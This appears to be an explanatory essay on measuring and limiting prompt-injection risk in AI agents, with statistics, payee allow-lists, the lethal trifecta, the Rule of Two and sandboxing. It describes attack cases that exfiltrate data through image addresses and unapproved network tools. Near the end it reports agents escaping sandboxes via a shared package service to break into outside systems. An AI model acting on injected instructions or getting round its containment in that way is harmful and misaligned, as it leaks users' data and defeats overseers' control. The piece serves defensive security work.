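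The tester should also count failed attempts that raise an alarm. In the DeepMind study, an attacker could fail 319 times without consequences, whereas Damianakis and Psounis point out that each failure in the real world is a chance to be caught. Suppose the shop's filters notice only 2 percent of failed attempts, independently. The probability that an attacker makes 150 failed attempts without setting off an alarm is

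0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent. A filter far too weak to stop individual attacks could still expose a long campaign, provided that someone can tell its alarms from the false ones and block the attacker in time.

The real probability would be higher if the attacker's attempts were similar, because a filter that missed one would tend to miss the rest. An attacker could also spread attempts over many accounts, or rent the same model and practise on it privately. If the shop kept the design of its filters secret, private practice would reveal less about them, so the attacker would still have to test the finished injection on the real system.

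## Deciding whether a deployment is safe enough

No published test matches the online shop's system, so the shop has to run its own. It should set a limit on the risk it will accept before testing, because an operator who has already seen the results can usually find a reason to accept them. The limit might be an amount of money, a number of leaked customer records, or both.

### Testing before launch

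A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. List every source of text that an outsider can influence and every action that nobody can undo. The shop's first list would include delivery notes, customers' replies and anything the agents saved from earlier tasks. The second would include emails, payments and deletions.
2. Test the whole system with its filters and kill switch on.
3. Use an attacker that adapts and runs on a model at least as strong as the best one available.
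4. Report the resistance rate at several numbers of tries, next to the share of harmless tasks the system completes.
5. Assume that every filter has failed, and measure how much harm a hijacked agent could do.
6. Repeat the test whenever the system gets a new model, and whenever a stronger model becomes available to attackers.

The first step is harder than it looks, because some outgoing routes don't resemble messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted instructions entered the app's long-term memory. The app then leaked the user's later conversations through the addresses of images it loaded. In another case, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a network diagnostic tool that could also send data out.

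In the second step, the tester should record both the attacks that affect the outside world and the cases in which an agent obeyed an injection but software blocked the result. The blocked cases show how much the deployment depends on that software as its last barrier.

A small company may not be able to carry out the third step itself. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker that they could reproduce, because most developers keep their code or models private to prevent misuse. The shop might have to pay a specialist. The US standards agency NIST also recommends adaptive tests, and advises testers to make repeated attempts and look at the results for each task. An average attack success rate of 1 percent across 100 tasks could mean that attacks on one task succeed every time.

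The fifth step needs no skilled attacker. The tester can replace each filter with a program that approves everything, tell the working agent directly to do what an attacker would want, and see what gets out.

### Reading a result of zero

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

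*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For the 720 failed attempts on each Claude model in auto mode, the bound is about 0.42 percent per attempt. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't establish that. At 0.42 percent, half of attackers would succeed within about 167 independent attempts each.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Tries for an even chance at that rate |
|---|---|---|
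| 72 | 4.1% | 17 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 690 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 6,900 |

The last column is always a little under a quarter of the first. A test in which every attack fails can't rule out that an attacker with about a quarter as many tries would have an even chance of success, no matter how long the test runs.

The second row may be too favourable to auto mode, because those attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios. If an injection that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add little information, and the first row is the better guide.

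The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Willison described Rehberger's attack, which was of a different kind and usually succeeded.

### When attackers learn from each try

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using each failure to choose the next attempt. In Kurakin and colleagues' swarm, for example, the 150th try builds on many earlier ones. This learning can make later tries more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. Later tries can also be less likely to succeed, if the attacker keeps submitting slight variations of something that doesn't work.

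The bound doesn't carry over to a stronger attacker either. When Gemini 3.7 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, all of its about 15,000 tries across 100 scenarios failed. If those tries had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 0.02 percent per try. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the rate was about 0.09 percent per try, more than four times that bound.

A tester can avoid the independence problem by counting campaigns instead of tries. A campaign is one attacker's whole effort against one scenario, and campaigns are roughly independent if the attacker starts each one without knowledge from the others. If 100 campaigns of 320 tries all fail, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed is about 3 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 failed campaigns, or about 96,000 tries against the whole system. The result applies only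 to that attacker with 320 tries per campaign.

### Compromises per year

Success rates are easier to judge as an expected number of compromises per year. The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose ten injections a day reach the shop, its filter misses 2 percent of them, and the working model obeys 3 percent of those that get past the filter. The expected number of compromises is

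10 × 365 × 0.02 × 0.03 ≈ 2.2 a year

At that rate, the shop has about an 11 percent chance of getting through a year without one.

Now suppose the model obeys half of the injections that beat the filter, because the same texts tend to fool both. The expected number becomes

10 × 365 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 36.5 a year

or about 36. Separate tests of the filter and the model could produce the same results in both cases. The filter would miss 2 percent of injections, and the model would obey 3 percent of all injections, but in the second case its failures would be concentrated among those the filter misses. Attackers can also create this overlap deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard defeated the two together.

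To tell the cases apart, the tester has to test the model on injections that got past the filter. Twenty would normally be enough, since the model should follow about ten of them in the second case and probably none or one in the first. If the filter misses 2 percent of attacks, finding twenty that get through takes about 1,000 attacks.

The number of injections per day is harder to estimate, and public records are little help. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP (2026), checked its latest list of risks against real incidents for the first time. According to a security vendor's summary, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies' defensive efforts,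 which is plausible, but such databases would also miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. The shop would be better off using its own filter's logs, though these leave out whatever the filter missed.

### What a list of approved payees changes

Suppose the shop's system also pays suppliers' invoices, and each compromise sends $5,000 to the attacker. At 36 compromises a year, the shop would lose about $180,000. Halving the filter's miss rate would save half of that. To have less than one compromise a year through filtering alone, the shop would need a filter that missed about one injection in 1,800 instead of one in 50.

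Alternatively, ordinary software could refuse any payment to an account that a person hasn't approved. The agent would still obey the attacker about 36 times a year, but it couldn't send money to an unapproved account.

Some risk would remain, because an approved supplier could plant an injection to inflate its own invoice. If one injection in 50 came from an approved supplier, about 0.7 compromises a year could still move money, costing the shop about $3,700. A maximum for each payment would reduce this loss further. The list also makes the shop's losses depend much less on how often the filter and the model fail on the same injections, which is hard to measure. That overlap changes the yearly loss by about $170,000 without the list, but by only about $3,400 with it.

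The list works only if the agent can't change it. Otherwise, an attacker could email false bank details and get the agent to update a supplier's entry. A person at the shop should confirm such changes by calling a number already on file. The list doesn't protect customer data, which needs its own limits.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simple way to find where a system needs such limits. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can make an agent with all three send out private data, and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

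Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route the data left by rather than by teaching the model to recognise the attack. But a vendor can't do this for customers who combine tools from several sources, because one tool may supply the private data and another a way to send it out.

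The shop's system has the whole trifecta in its customer records, delivery notes and email. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published for the security company Sophos, that agents in businesses often have all three properties.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, and a hijacked agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to these harms. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

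- (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- (C) it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. To remove A, the assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. To remove B, it could run in a test environment without real data. To limit C, it could send messages only after a person has checked the draft, or only to trusted recipients, much as the shop's list limits payments. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

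Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

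Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer must decide in advance which systems are sensitive. Under a similar 2019 rule from Google's Chrome team (*Chromium Docs*, quoted by Willison, 2025), code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A programmer can look up which language a piece of code uses, but deciding whether the shop's public web page is a sensitive system takes judgement.

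The rule can also mislead a developer who applies it to each agent separately. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, neither the database agent nor the email agent seemed to have all three properties, yet together they leaked the data. The developer of a multi-agent system has to count the properties of the whole group, and treat a message between agents as untrusted if outside text could have influenced it.

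### Least privilege and sandboxes

The principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examined eleven real attacks on agents, and in at least six of them the agent had more permissions than it needed. In all eleven, information also flowed somewhere it shouldn't have, so systems need to limit where data can go as well as what agents can access.

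OWASP's 2026 list gives similar advice. Invicti quotes its recommendation to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list tells developers to expect injections to get through and to limit the number of tools an agent has, what each tool can do and the permissions each tool has. Excessive agency, the risk that an agent can do more than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third.

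A sandbox applies the same principle to a running program by isolating it from the rest of the computer and the network. For coding agents, Willison endorses Rehberger's recommendations to restrict outgoing connections and to keep passwords and cloud credentials out of the sandbox, so that an injection can't use the agent to steal them.

A sandbox can fail if it has an exit that its designers overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, when some of the models' safeguards were off. Agents in separate sandboxes could all reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and to get around the sandboxes' limits on direct connections, since the service could make requests on their behalf. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,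 and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all without direction from an outside attacker.

The paper concludes that the sandboxes were incomplete, not that containing capable agents is impossible. It also points out that when a developer tightens an explicit rule, the new rule still blocks everything the old one did, provided the software enforces it correctly. Retraining or adjusting a model doesn't guarantee this. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode's checker against Apollo Research's attacks, the checker caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

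### What the limits cost

Each of these limits reduces what an agent can do. An email assistant that reads only messages from known senders can't help with a new customer's enquiry. A payment agent with a fixed list of payees can't pay a new supplier until someone approves the account. CaMeL's separation of instructions from data lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark.

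People may loosen or turn off limits that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

This is a problem for the Rule of Two, which relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. People who approve many actions in a row tend to stop reading them, as the testers did in Anthropic's study. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

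Approval may work better when people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans more carefully. The shop's manager could review the recipients and a sample message, then approve all 600 emails as one batch instead of approving each separately.

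Meta acknowledges that human approval works poorly for some uses, such as agents that run in the background, and plans to research oversight agents that could do the checking. The defence would then depend on a model's judgement again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a language model as the final check because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow. But it concedes that writing exact rules for open-ended requests is an unsolved problem, since software can't easily enforce an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data".

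How much usefulness the shop gives up for safety therefore depends on the task. For late-delivery notices, the shop could use a fixed template, let software fill in the name, order number and new date, and send each message only to the address on the order. No agent would need to read the delivery notes, so an injection in them would have no effect. But the system would also miss a customer's note about being away until Friday, and an ordinary mail-merge program could do the same job. An agent would help only where the free text matters, and there it could draft replies for a person to read before they go out.
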